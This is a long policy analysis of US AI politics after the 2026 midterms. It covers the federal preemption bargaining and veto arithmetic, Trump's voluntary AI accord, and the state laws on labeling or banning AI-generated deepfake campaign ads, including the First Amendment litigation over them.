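Voters in nearly every place that held a data center referendum chose restrictions, but very few voters nationally called data centers their top issue. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (*AISN #85*), Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) concede that it is unclear how strongly AI affected congressional races. Their concession is somewhat more credible because their organization would benefit from a clear answer.

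A light-touch regulator would naturally treat the data center backlash as a problem of electricity prices and land use. Congress or the states could make data centers pay for the grid capacity they need without requiring licenses for AI models.

Local bans are awkward for libertarians in a different way. A ban restricts what owners may build on their own land, but the people who would live next to the building make that decision. Someone who values both property rights and local control has to choose between them, and a "light touch" approach doesn't settle which should prevail.

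The main objection comes from people who think voters wanted more than cheaper power. Trahan (2026), a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Haven (2026), who directs Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, goes further. *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* argues that a majority took a stand against the tech industry, data centers and monopoly power.

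The election returns can't support such a specific reading, but legislators don't need it to justify guardrails. They can act on polls about AI rules or on the merits of the rules.

### The debate the results landed in

The existing policy debate is largely about preemption, meaning whether federal rules should override state AI laws. Congress had been stuck on it for more than a year. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a preemption provision that failed in mid-2025 would have eliminated nearly all state rules aimed specifically at AI without replacing them. Its supporters then tried to attach a version to the annual defense bill. The institute concluded that any future attempt would have to include substantive federal rules to have a realistic chance.

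On March 20, 2026, the Trump administration released a National Policy Framework for AI to guide Congress in writing a national law. McGarry (2026), in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, welcomed it as a remedy for the "irregular patchwork" of state laws, naming California, Colorado and New York as the worst offenders. The Center for Data Innovation's *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (2026) argues that fifty legal regimes for one general-purpose technology would slow its deployment and raise compliance costs. States would keep their generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud. Democrats complained that the White House had left out workers, privacy, consumer redress and any serious role for the states.

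No AI legislation had passed by the fall. In mid-September, Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) reported that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. The same day, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. Two weeks later Johnson went to the White House with AI executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

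After the election, Johnson's successor will set the agenda and will want to bring AI bills to the floor. Republicans can no longer pass preemption on their own terms, but the same president will still decide whether to sign any bill that Congress passes.

### Londono's argument from the veto

Cato's more specific advice to the new Congress starts from that fact. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published on November 13, Juan Londono (2026) expects members to want heavy-handed regulation. But the president, whose administration prefers a light touch, could veto any bill. Londono sees this as a unique opportunity to pass a law that addresses the core concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation.

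A light-touch approach can still involve some action. In an earlier Washington Examiner op-ed, Londono argued that the administration should avoid "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people fully understand its benefits.

The bargaining logic is easier to test with a scale of strictness, where 0 stands for no federal AI rules and 10 for a ban on advanced AI development. Let q be the position of current federal law, t the position Trump would like best, and c the position the Democratic majority would like best. Trump signs a bill if it is at least as close to t as current law is. If he wants somewhat stricter rules than exist now, so that t is above q, the strictest bill he will sign is

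b = 2t − q

For example, if q = 2, t = 3 and c = 8 (invented numbers), the strictest bill Trump would sign is 4. Democrats want 8, but they prefer 4 to the 2 they have now, so they pass a bill at 4. This is roughly the outcome Londono hopes for, in which Congress pushes for legislation and the veto keeps it mild.

If Trump is happy with current law or thinks it already too strict (t is no higher than q), he vetoes every bill that tightens the rules, and the result is instead deadlock. Londono's argument therefore holds only if Trump wants at least some new federal regulation.

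The evidence on whether Trump would sign a bill regulating AI is mixed. In September, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and blamed warnings about the speed of AI on unidentified "negative forces." He also said he didn't want to give up America's edge over China. Those views are equally compatible with signing a modest bill and vetoing everything.

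### Who can block what

A bill can fail at several points, including the veto. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, in which a minority prolongs debate to prevent a vote. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes.

Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* on the morning after the election, with votes still coming in, that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. The table uses those projections.

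| Step | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 29 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

(The table assumes full attendance and no Democratic defections.)

With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, which is a realistic target. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republicans in the Senate (a quarter of them) and 29 in the House (about a sixth). If Democrats ended up with 54 Senate seats instead, they would need six Republican senators to end a filibuster and thirteen to override a veto. They could abolish the filibuster for legislation by majority vote, but that would not change the number of votes needed to override a veto.

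So Londono is right that the president's preferences will constrain the law, but Congress could still override a veto. It overrode one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, on the annual defense bill, because enough Republicans cared more about the bill than about his objections. Trump had vetoed it partly because it didn't repeal online platforms' protection from lawsuits over what users post.

AI rules attached to a bill of that kind would be much harder to veto than the same rules on their own. Franzen writes that the majorities also give Democrats leverage through spending negotiations and the power to block nominees. Londono's scale doesn't account for any of these three sources of leverage. Each gives the president more to lose from a veto, so Democrats could get a stricter law than the scale allows.

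No preemption bill can reach the president without votes from Democrats, so they can block one too, and state law is the most valuable thing they have to trade.

### State laws and the possibility of deadlock

The administration wants preemption, and most Democrats want to keep the state laws. To include this in the calculation, let v be the value of preemption to Trump and k the cost to Democrats of giving up state laws, both in points on the same scale. Trump would then accept a stricter federal law in return for preemption, up to 2t − q + v. Democrats would insist on a federal law strict enough to make up for their loss, of at least q + k. A bargain exists only if

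q + k ≤ 2t − q + v

With q = 2 and t = 3 as before, and preemption worth 2 points to Trump, he would sign a law as strict as 6. If keeping state laws is worth 3 points to Democrats, they would accept 5 or higher, and the two sides could settle between 5 and 6. A law in that range would be stricter than the 4 they would have reached without preemption. If keeping state laws is worth 5 points to Democrats, they would need at least a 7, and there would be no deal.

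This fits the conclusion the Institute for Law & AI drew from the failed attempt of 2025, when supporters of preemption offered Democrats almost nothing in return. It also makes Londono's outcome less secure than it looks. A light-touch federal law that overrides strict state laws could leave AI companies with fewer obligations than they have now, which would give Democrats no reason to vote for it.

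As the patchwork of state laws grows, companies will press Trump harder for a single standard, which raises v. But every state law that Democrats like also raises k. California and New York have already acted, so Democrats can get some of what they want without the president.

A narrower form of preemption might make a deal easier because Democrats would give up less, though Trump would also gain less. Congress could, for example, take over rules about how companies build and test the most powerful models, and leave chatbots, deepfakes and prices set by algorithms to the states. This would help only if the rules Congress takes over matter more to companies than to state legislators. That is plausible for the most powerful models, because few states have the staff to test them and a developer can't easily build a separate model for each state.

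Democrats could also wait. A Democratic president elected in 2028 could sign a much stricter bill than Trump would, and repeated Trump vetoes would make a decent campaign issue until then. Trahan argues against waiting. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, expected a brief policy window right after the midterms, followed by "political chaos" once the presidential primaries begin. On that timetable, most of the serious bargaining would have to happen in 2027.

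Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, warned Democrats that years of argument about social media after 2016 produced no meaningful regulation from Congress, and that judges and juries ended up regulating the platforms. Newton added that AI is developing much faster, so a delay of the same length would do more harm, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

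Haven blames the industry's influence, saying legislators from both parties have a history of giving in to its money, its access and its warnings that regulation will damage the economy and national security. Haven expects tech companies, which had aligned themselves with Republicans, to spend heavily to win Democrats back.

Hashim expects the industry's political money to have less influence, because its committees did badly in November and members of Congress will fear them less. Both effects could occur, but Haven's seems more likely, because losing one race in South Carolina doesn't prevent the AI industry's main committee from gaining allies.

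### Trump's accord and Spicer's proposal

Sean Spicer suggests that Republicans write Trump's own AI accord into law. The accord is the most concrete evidence of what position Trump might prefer, because he has signed it.

Trump announced the accord on September 29. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI. The accord's formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

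The accord sets out four voluntary steps for each company, including adopting "robust internal controls," having an independent external auditor assess whether the controls are working, and setting up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding." He suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise," and said he would name someone to oversee it. Amodei, standing with him, was more cautious and said the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was still under discussion.

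Spicer can cite the accord itself, which states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." A bill that did so would be hard for Trump to veto and awkward for the signatories to oppose. It would also strengthen the commitments, because a company can drop a voluntary one whenever it becomes inconvenient, and the accord covers only its signatories.

To codify it, Congress would have to settle many questions that a short voluntary document can leave open, including which companies the law covers, who qualifies as an independent auditor, whether the public sees the reports, and what happens to a company that fails.

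The audits are the weak point, because the auditor checks whether a company's controls work, and the company designs those controls. A developer with undemanding controls could pass every year. Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company didn't write. An AI audit law would need an equivalent, such as a list of dangerous capabilities that every developer must test for. Much of the dispute over a federal standard is about what to put on that list.

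The accord as written is probably only slightly stricter than current law. Democrats might accept it as a first step if it left state laws alone, but they would be very unlikely to accept it in exchange for preemption. Spicer's proposal could therefore become law in a form that gives Republicans something to campaign on but leaves companies with the patchwork of state laws they most wanted to escape.

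### Three forecasts

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets and limited government, published its scholars' forecasts the day after the vote in *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026). Adam Thierer, who covers AI governance there, doesn't expect a Democratic Congress to pass comprehensive federal legislation. He thinks Democrats will prefer investigations and subpoenas to working with the White House, and that states will therefore keep adding to the patchwork of laws.

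Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, publishes analysis by various legal scholars and has no set position on regulation. In its assessment, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Lisa Klaassen, Kate Klonick and Athena Smith (2026) agree that the midterms won't end the patchwork, but they think the result could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe.

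Hashim, who writes for the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the boldest prediction. He suspects a strong law on frontier models will pass in the first few months of 2027.

| Source | Federal standard | Preemption | Oversight of companies | Role of the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute (Thierer) | Comprehensive law unlikely | None in prospect | Investigations and subpoenas | Add more laws, at a growing cost to companies |
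| Smith and colleagues, Lawfare | Possible | Not enough to end the patchwork | Tougher | Remain regulators in their own right |
| Hashim, Transformer | Strong law likely in early 2027 | Narrower than in an earlier bipartisan bill | Mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models | Keep whatever the narrower clause leaves them |
| Spicer | Trump's accord made law | Only if Congress adds it to the accord's steps | External auditors and board committees | Unchanged unless Congress adds preemption |

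All four allow for state laws surviving in some form, and none expects Congress to leave AI companies alone. They disagree about whether Democrats and Trump can make a deal.

Thierer expects new state rules on chatbots, deepfakes, algorithmic pricing and robots, as well as heavier conditions on data centers. He dislikes this prospect, so wishful thinking can't explain his forecast, although advocates sometimes exaggerate a danger in order to prevent it. R Street has long wanted Congress to take the lead from the states, and its *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) already described state AI regulation as a major policy battleground. Thierer thinks small companies that build applications on top of AI models would suffer most, and he also fears for open source AI. The claim about small companies is reasonable, because a compliance department costs about the same whether a firm has a thousand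 customers or a hundred million. But many state laws exempt smaller firms, and the damage from the patchwork of state laws depends on how common those exemptions are.

His premise that investigations will replace legislation is weaker. Different committees can do both at once, and hearings are a normal way to build support for a bill. Members can also hope that a company's embarrassing testimony will win over the few Republicans they need.

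Hashim's forecast depends on Trump as well as on the Senate. He gives several reasons why Trump might sign a law that would have been unthinkable a year earlier. Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers who steered him toward the industry. AI companies may soften their opposition to prepare for a possible Democratic president. AI's effects and risks are also becoming harder to ignore. The argument about the companies is the most persuasive, since some of them have already accepted outside audits in writing. The argument about the advisers is a guess about Trump's mood, and Hashim says that nothing is certain with Trump.

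The law Hashim describes would be stricter than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. It would have narrower preemption and require government approval of the most powerful models. If Trump's preferred position is close to the accord he signed, which is very different from Hashim's bill, the bill would need to include preemption valuable enough to win his support, but Hashim expects preemption to shrink. A more modest law like the FRONTIER Act looks considerably more likely than Hashim's.

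The Lawfare assessment also cites the roughly $2.5 trillion that technology shares lost in the days after the vote, which Smith and colleagues interpret as investors' response to the new political landscape. The drop is decent evidence that investors expected the result to hurt tech companies, but it doesn't show that they expected a federal AI law, because limits on data centers would hurt the same companies.

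Congress can copy European rules or invite European regulators to testify, but the president conducts foreign policy, so formal cooperation with Europe before 2029 would need Trump's agreement.

### What Democrats say they will do

Oversight is the safest of these predictions because it needs neither the president's signature nor Republican votes. Ted Lieu, the vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus, said after the election that the new Congress would call AI companies in for hearings and insist on "reasonable guardrails." Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would issue so many subpoenas that they would need new forests. In *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, Hendrix (2026) took the winners' victory speeches as a sign that holding large tech companies accountable would remain a defining issue.

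R Street's Josh Withrow expects some of the hearings to help prepare antitrust cases. Congress can't bring such cases, so they too would depend on the executive branch, state attorneys general or a later administration. His colleague Nicholas Thielman expects more support for "AI New Deal" bills, which would pay for job training and better unemployment benefits. Thielman sees no clear evidence yet that AI is affecting the labor market, and would rather have Congress push states to recognize one another's occupational licenses. License recognition could be useful whether or not AI takes jobs, and might attract Republicans.

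Democrats are less united on what guardrails should mean. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Lieu's guardrails could mean almost anything short of that. Without an agreed position, Democrats will find it harder to bargain with others.

Elizabeth Nolan Brown attacks the whole agenda in Reason's *Democrats have big plans for artificial intelligence* (2026). Some of her objections, about privacy, free speech and losing ground to China, are familiar. She argues, for example, that age limits on chatbots would require everyone to prove their age.

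Another of Brown's arguments poses a real problem for Democrats in particular. She argues that if the government can decide whether an AI company may expand or even exist, the company will find it hard to refuse government requests, such as those involving weapons or mass surveillance. The Trump administration would hold that power until January 2029. A Congress elected to restrain Trump might hesitate to give his officials the power to approve or forbid AI models.

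That worry gives Democrats another reason, besides the veto, to avoid the approval system that Hashim predicts. They could choose rules that leave less to officials' discretion, such as required safety testing with published results, or a right for injured people to sue. The right to sue already has some Republican support. Brown's list of objectionable ideas includes a bill from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley that would let victims sue AI companies, as well as Hawley's bipartisan bill on children and chatbots. Libertarians at Reason oppose both, but bills with a Republican sponsor have an advantage in a Senate where Democrats need at least four Republican votes.

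These plans were still at an early stage in November. Four days after the vote, Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, described incoming members as already preparing a slew of regulations. On November 23, Haven described wish lists still in progress and hearings still being planned. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless the outgoing Congress passes it first. If Trahan and Obernolte's bill comes back in 2027, the main things to check will be which Republican senators are willing to support it and what it says about preemption.

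## Labels, bans and campaign norms for AI-generated ads

Congress was deadlocked on broader AI legislation, and on election day no federal law required sponsors to use a disclosure label, a notice in an ad that AI was used to make it. About 30 states had adopted rules for AI in campaign ads that either required labels in at least some cases or banned certain deepfakes. Most of the known AI-generated ads still ran without a label.

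### Federal rules on election day

Two federal agencies considered rules for AI-generated ads in 2024 but did little. In September, the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, declined to write rules on AI. It said its existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever the technology. But that ban mainly covers candidates who pretend to speak for an opponent, so it probably doesn't cover an attack ad that openly names its sponsor.

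The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024, soon after the fake Biden call, that federal limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. It later proposed requiring broadcasters to announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content. In September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project noted that there was still no federal mandate for AI disclaimers.

### What the states require

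The best current count is 31 states with laws on election deepfakes. Pluribus News' *Midterms put deepfake election laws to test* reported that number in July, based on records from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Public Citizen's own *Tracker* shows enacted laws in 32 states as of June 15, not counting Massachusetts, whose law expired in 2025. Removing Hawaii, where a judge struck down the law, gives 31.

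MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also gives 31, but its total includes laws that courts have blocked, so the totals match partly by coincidence. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 29 in August, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026).

Most of these laws require a label. Oregon's Senate Bill 1571, from 2024, requires campaigns to disclose AI use when an ad shows something that "a reasonable person would believe is of a real individual" but that never happened. A judge can fine violators up to $10,000 (VanderHart, 2026, *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*). California's AB 2355 prescribes the wording "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" (quoted in WashU Law's *Political Media*).

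Minnesota, Texas and Maryland ban deceptive deepfakes instead. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the Minnesota statute, which makes it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown. The sponsor must also intend to hurt a candidate or influence the result. WashU Law notes that the ban applies with or without a disclosure. Texas bans deepfakes only in the last 30 days. Maryland's ban runs all year and took effect on June 1, 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. (MultiState lists Oregon as a fourth state with a ban, but VanderHart and Axios both describe its law as a disclosure requirement.)

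A few states instead let people sue over the use of their face or voice. In Montana and Virginia, a candidate could sue over an AI imitation much as a company sues for trademark infringement, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

### How often labels appeared

On September 4, 69 percent of the AI-generated ads on the Wesleyan list had no AI disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending. Spending averaged roughly $550,000 per unlabeled ad, compared with $350,000 per labeled ad. By mid-October the list had grown to more than 220 ads. About 70 percent were unlabeled, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), which relays the New York Times. Rogelberg puts the share at more than 70 percent.

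The true share is almost certainly higher, because labeled ads are easier for the researchers to find.

### Lawbreaking or gaps in the law?

Public Citizen's list shows no enacted law requiring labels on AI-generated ads in Georgia, North Carolina, Ohio or Oklahoma, so an unlabeled ad in those states was not necessarily illegal. The Oklahoma ad with the artificial Hillary Clinton had no disclosure, but the state's deepfake bills had failed in May. In North Carolina, Michael Lee put a disclaimer on "Bonkers Bichler" even though no AI law required it.

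Many laws also apply only in the weeks or months before an election. A 90-day window before the November 3 election opened on August 5, and Texas's 30-day window opened on October 4. The video of Talarico in a dress, which Citizens for Sanity announced in June, came out months too early for the Texas ban to apply.

Timing doesn't seem to be the main explanation, though. If it were, the unlabeled share should have fallen once the windows opened. The September list contained about 113 unlabeled ads and the October list about 154, so roughly 41 of the 56 ads added in between had no label. That is 73 percent, slightly more than before. (The October percentage is rounded, so the figure for the added ads could be anywhere from about 65 to 80 percent.)

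The content of the ads probably explains more. Raw Story reports that nearly half of the ads on the October list showed AI-generated versions of real politicians. The others might show an invented crowd or street scene, which a law like Oregon's may not cover because it was written for fake depictions of real people. Those ads could make up most, but not all, of the unlabeled 70 percent. Even if none of them had a label, between 30 and 40 ads showing AI-generated politicians must also have run without one. These ads are the most likely to have broken a law, although some ran in states that had none and others were obvious satire.

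Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, is the best-documented case of a candidate running unlabeled AI ads. One of his ads shows AI-generated versions of Governor Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani, now mayor of New York City, strolling through a park while a voiceover mocks them. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) reports that the ad doesn't mention AI, although New York law requires political communications to do so. Blakeman had posted at least 22 AI attack ads by mid-October, and only a few disclosed the use of AI. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint in August. That doesn't prove he broke the law, but a fairly realistic, unlabeled ad in a state that requires labels looks more like a violation than a gap in the law.

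Some AI content comes from people the laws don't cover. Many of the laws apply to campaigns but not to social media users, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. Charles Curran, who made the Batman video for Spencer Pratt, wasn't working for the campaign.

Most of the missing labels are therefore probably due to gaps in the labeling rules, though a few dozen ads may have violated them. A more exact split would require counts of unlabeled ads by state, which the published data don't include.

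Enforcement has also been too slow to help voters. Oregon's law took effect before the 2024 election but had its first test only in 2026. A Democratic candidate in another district complained about Jonathan Lockwood's videos on May 15, a few days before the primary. State officials were still investigating in August.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of deepfake laws say they violate the First Amendment. The argument has four premises:

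1. The Constitution protects political speech even when it is false.
2. A law against deceptive depictions of candidates restricts speech because of its content. Courts therefore apply strict scrutiny, which means the state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.
3. Such laws go beyond the established exceptions for defamation and fraud.
4. Less restrictive ways to protect elections exist.

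In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down California's AB 2839 as unconstitutional. The law banned deceptive election media and let anyone who received such media sue. The lead plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, had made a parody ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire."

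The first premise is settled law, because the Supreme Court refused in 2012 to treat false speech as generally unprotected. California didn't contest that strict scrutiny applied, which settles much of the second. AB 2839 also punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that flattered one. A legislature could easily fix that imbalance, but the new law would still have to pass strict scrutiny.

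The third premise creates a dilemma for the states. Defamation law already provides a remedy when a deepfake damages someone's reputation with a falsehood. To punish other deepfakes, a state needs another reason, and Mendez thought a mere likelihood of harm was not enough. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), which defended AB 2839, compared the law to bans on impersonating officials and on using someone's likeness without permission. But the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California pointed out that the brief acknowledged the law "sweeps more broadly."

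Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Mendez thought California could rely on fact-checking, education and existing lawsuits. The state's expert replied that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The state has a point about timing, since winning a defamation case later doesn't undo an election. Mendez agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But the state must prove that the gentler methods would fail, and Mendez found no substantial evidence of that.

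The states haven't gained much better evidence from the 2026 campaign, since the effect of AI ads on votes remains unknown. Under strict scrutiny the state has the burden of proof, so this uncertainty favors whoever challenges the law.

### Where the court cases stand

In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 on similar grounds. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reports that Park also found the law too vague, because speakers had to guess whether they were recklessly disregarding a "risk" to a candidate's prospects. Officials enforcing the law would have had to make the same guess, and could have used it against views they disliked. Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026) called the ruling an important victory for satire.

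| Law | What it does | Latest ruling found | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Bans deceptive election media, with labels required for satire | District court struck it down, August 2025 | Blocked |
| California AB 2655 | Makes large platforms remove candidate deepfakes that users report | District court struck it down, August 2025 | Blocked; state appealed |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Bans deceptive ads unless they carry a prominent disclaimer | District court struck it down, January 2026 | Blocked |
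| Minnesota's 2023 law | Bans deepfakes near elections, labeled or not | Appeals court refused to suspend it, February 2026 | In force while lawsuits continue |

Minnesota's success in keeping its political deepfake ban in force is weak evidence that the ban is constitutional. The appeals court refused to suspend the law because a state legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court then declined to rehear the case, which is on hold for possible coordination with a lawsuit by Elon Musk's X Corp. (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*). In X's lawsuit, a judge found that the company lacked standing to claim that the ban conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge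 To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*).

The California appeal seems to concern only AB 2655, the state's platform law. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, describes briefs from January and March 2026 that argue about that law. If the appeal is limited to AB 2655, the ruling against AB 2839 stands, and the Ninth Circuit may not decide soon whether a state can punish people who make deepfakes.

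### Do labels burden speech less than bans?

Supporters of labels reply that a disclosure law lets the sponsor run the ad. The R Street Institute described disclosure as a familiar requirement, since campaigns already have to say who paid for certain ads. It thought the Texas and Minnesota bans were on "shaky legal ground." The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in Citizens United in 2010, striking down limits on corporate election spending but upholding disclaimers that identify an ad's sponsor.

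This is a good argument for a short factual label, but it is weaker for the labels Hawaii and California required, because a label that covers most of the screen is close to a ban. Hawaii allowed deceptive ads if they carried a disclaimer, which had to stay on screen for the whole video in letters at least as large as any other text. California required a label on satire. Mendez thought this would "kill the joke," and Kohls's lawyers say the label would have been too big to fit on his videos.

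A sponsor label such as "Paid for by Blakeman for New York" rarely makes viewers doubt what they are watching, but an AI label may well do so, even when the ad is honest. Neither ruling decided whether a modest label on realistic paid ads would be constitutional, and other courts don't have to follow a district court's decision.

### Three kinds of ad

The difference between labels and bans matters more for some ads than for others. Lockwood's video of Janelle Bynum and Tina Kotek is an obvious caricature in which Kotek's eyes glow red, Bynum has claws, and blood pours from the mouth of a winged goat. Lockwood told officials that no one could mistake the ads for the real thing, and Oregon's "reasonable person" test seems to support him. The law also exempts satire. A label would do little good because viewers can already tell that the video isn't real, though a label needn't ruin an ad. Lee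 made the disclaimer on "Bonkers Bichler" part of the joke, which a sponsor can do only if the law doesn't dictate the wording.

A realistic fabricated scene is a better target for regulation. In Kentucky's 4th District, an ad against Representative Thomas Massie in the Republican primary showed him in an invented romance with two Democratic congresswomen, Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* reports that parts of it looked like real footage of the three walking, dining and laughing. The ad opened with a notice that it was satirical and made with AI. Someone who tuned in ten seconds late would have missed it, which is the best reason to keep a label on screen throughout.

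The Examiner also describes an ad by Representative Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, in which AI enlarged the crowd. The ad shows a weakness in laws about depictions of people. An inflated crowd may mislead voters about a candidate's popularity without attributing false words to anyone, while such laws cover a fake romance that most viewers would probably recognize as a joke.

A real quotation in a synthetic voice is the hardest case. Suppose a senator wrote a callous sentence in a post years ago, and in an opponent's ad an AI-generated version of the senator reads it aloud with a smirk. The words are accurate, but the senator never spoke them that way, and the smirk may affect viewers more than the sentence does. Oregon's law refers to "speech" that did not occur, so much would depend on whether that word means the statement or the performance.

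An ordinary AI label could also mislead viewers here, because some would conclude that the quotation was fake. A notice such as "Real quotation, AI voice" would be more accurate. Banning the ad would be hard to defend, because the senator really said the words and the AI voice is easy to disclose.

| Ad | Oregon's label law | Minnesota's ban | A rule that every AI-generated ad needs a label |
|---|---|---|---|
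| Obvious caricature | Probably no label needed | Probably allowed | Label that adds little |
| Realistic fabricated scene | Label needed unless it is satire | Probably banned in the last 90 days if meant to affect the election | Useful label |
| Real quotation in a synthetic voice | Unclear | Unclear | Label that may cast doubt on true words |

A rule for realistic depictions of things that never happened works better for the first two ads than a rule for all AI, but it would need an extra provision to cover the third.

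### What labels do to viewers

A label can help only if viewers notice it, and as many as 37 percent of viewers missed it in the study that Engadget described. At that rate, if the label has no effect on those who miss it, its average effect is 63 percent of its effect on those who notice. Voters at home pay less attention than study participants, so the real loss is probably larger.

Labels also seem to hurt the sponsor. The same study found that viewers distrusted candidates who used generative AI, and the experiment by the consultants' foundation found that viewers trusted videos with disclaimers less, even when the videos were real. Neither result shows how much a label protects the target of an attack, because viewers might think less of the sponsor for using AI and still remember the accusation.

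To separate these effects, researchers could show four groups the same attack, either as real footage or as an AI version, each with or without a label. They would then ask viewers separately whether the event happened and what they thought of the sponsor and of the target. Asking again two weeks later would show whether people remember the accusation but forget the label. A fifth group that sees no attack would show whether the label removes the damage or only reduces it.

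Labeling some AI ads could also mislead viewers about the rest, because people who expect a notice may take its absence as a sign that the footage is real. With at least 70 percent of known AI ads unlabeled, they would often be wrong.

Labels are rare partly because they can hurt the sponsor. In a March Marist University poll included in a FiftyPlusOne roundup, 85 percent of Americans said AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, and a campaign that labels its ad invites that suspicion. Oregon's maximum fine of $10,000 is about 1.5 percent of the average spending on an AI ad on the Wesleyan list, so a sponsor who expects the label to hurt has little financial reason to use it. Some other states threaten jail, which may deter more people but would also strengthen the free-speech objection.

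### Platforms, consultants and candidates

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube have their own disclosure rules for political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. These rules can apply to campaigns in states without a law on AI ads, which makes them the closest thing to a national standard. But they apply specifically to political ads, so they may not cover ordinary posts, through which many AI videos spread. Lockwood's video of the Satanic altar got more than 300,000 views on his campaign's Facebook page.

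Television stations have less freedom than platforms to reject ads. Federal law forbids them to censor a candidate's own ads, so they can't refuse one for being deceptive, but they can turn down ads from super PACs and other outside groups.

The American Association of Political Consultants declared in 2023 that deceptive deepfakes violate its code of ethics. It can enforce the code only against its members, and it must decide what counts as deceptive. The association opposes labeling every use of AI. According to Raw Story, its representative Julie Sweet said disclaimers can make honest ads look untrustworthy, and the group is lobbying for a federal law that would override state rules and require labels only on deceptive AI content.

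Consultants have an interest in fewer labels, but the experiment by the association's foundation supports Sweet's point about honest ads. The rule also resembles one that the wider advertising industry adopted for commercial ads. That January 2026 standard from the IAB (2026), the trade group for digital advertising, calls for consumer labels only when AI could mislead a reasonable person about "authenticity, identity, or representation." In politics, though, the sponsor would be the first to judge whether its own attack ad is deceptive. Requiring labels on any realistic depiction of something that didn't happen would give sponsors fewer excuses for leaving them off.

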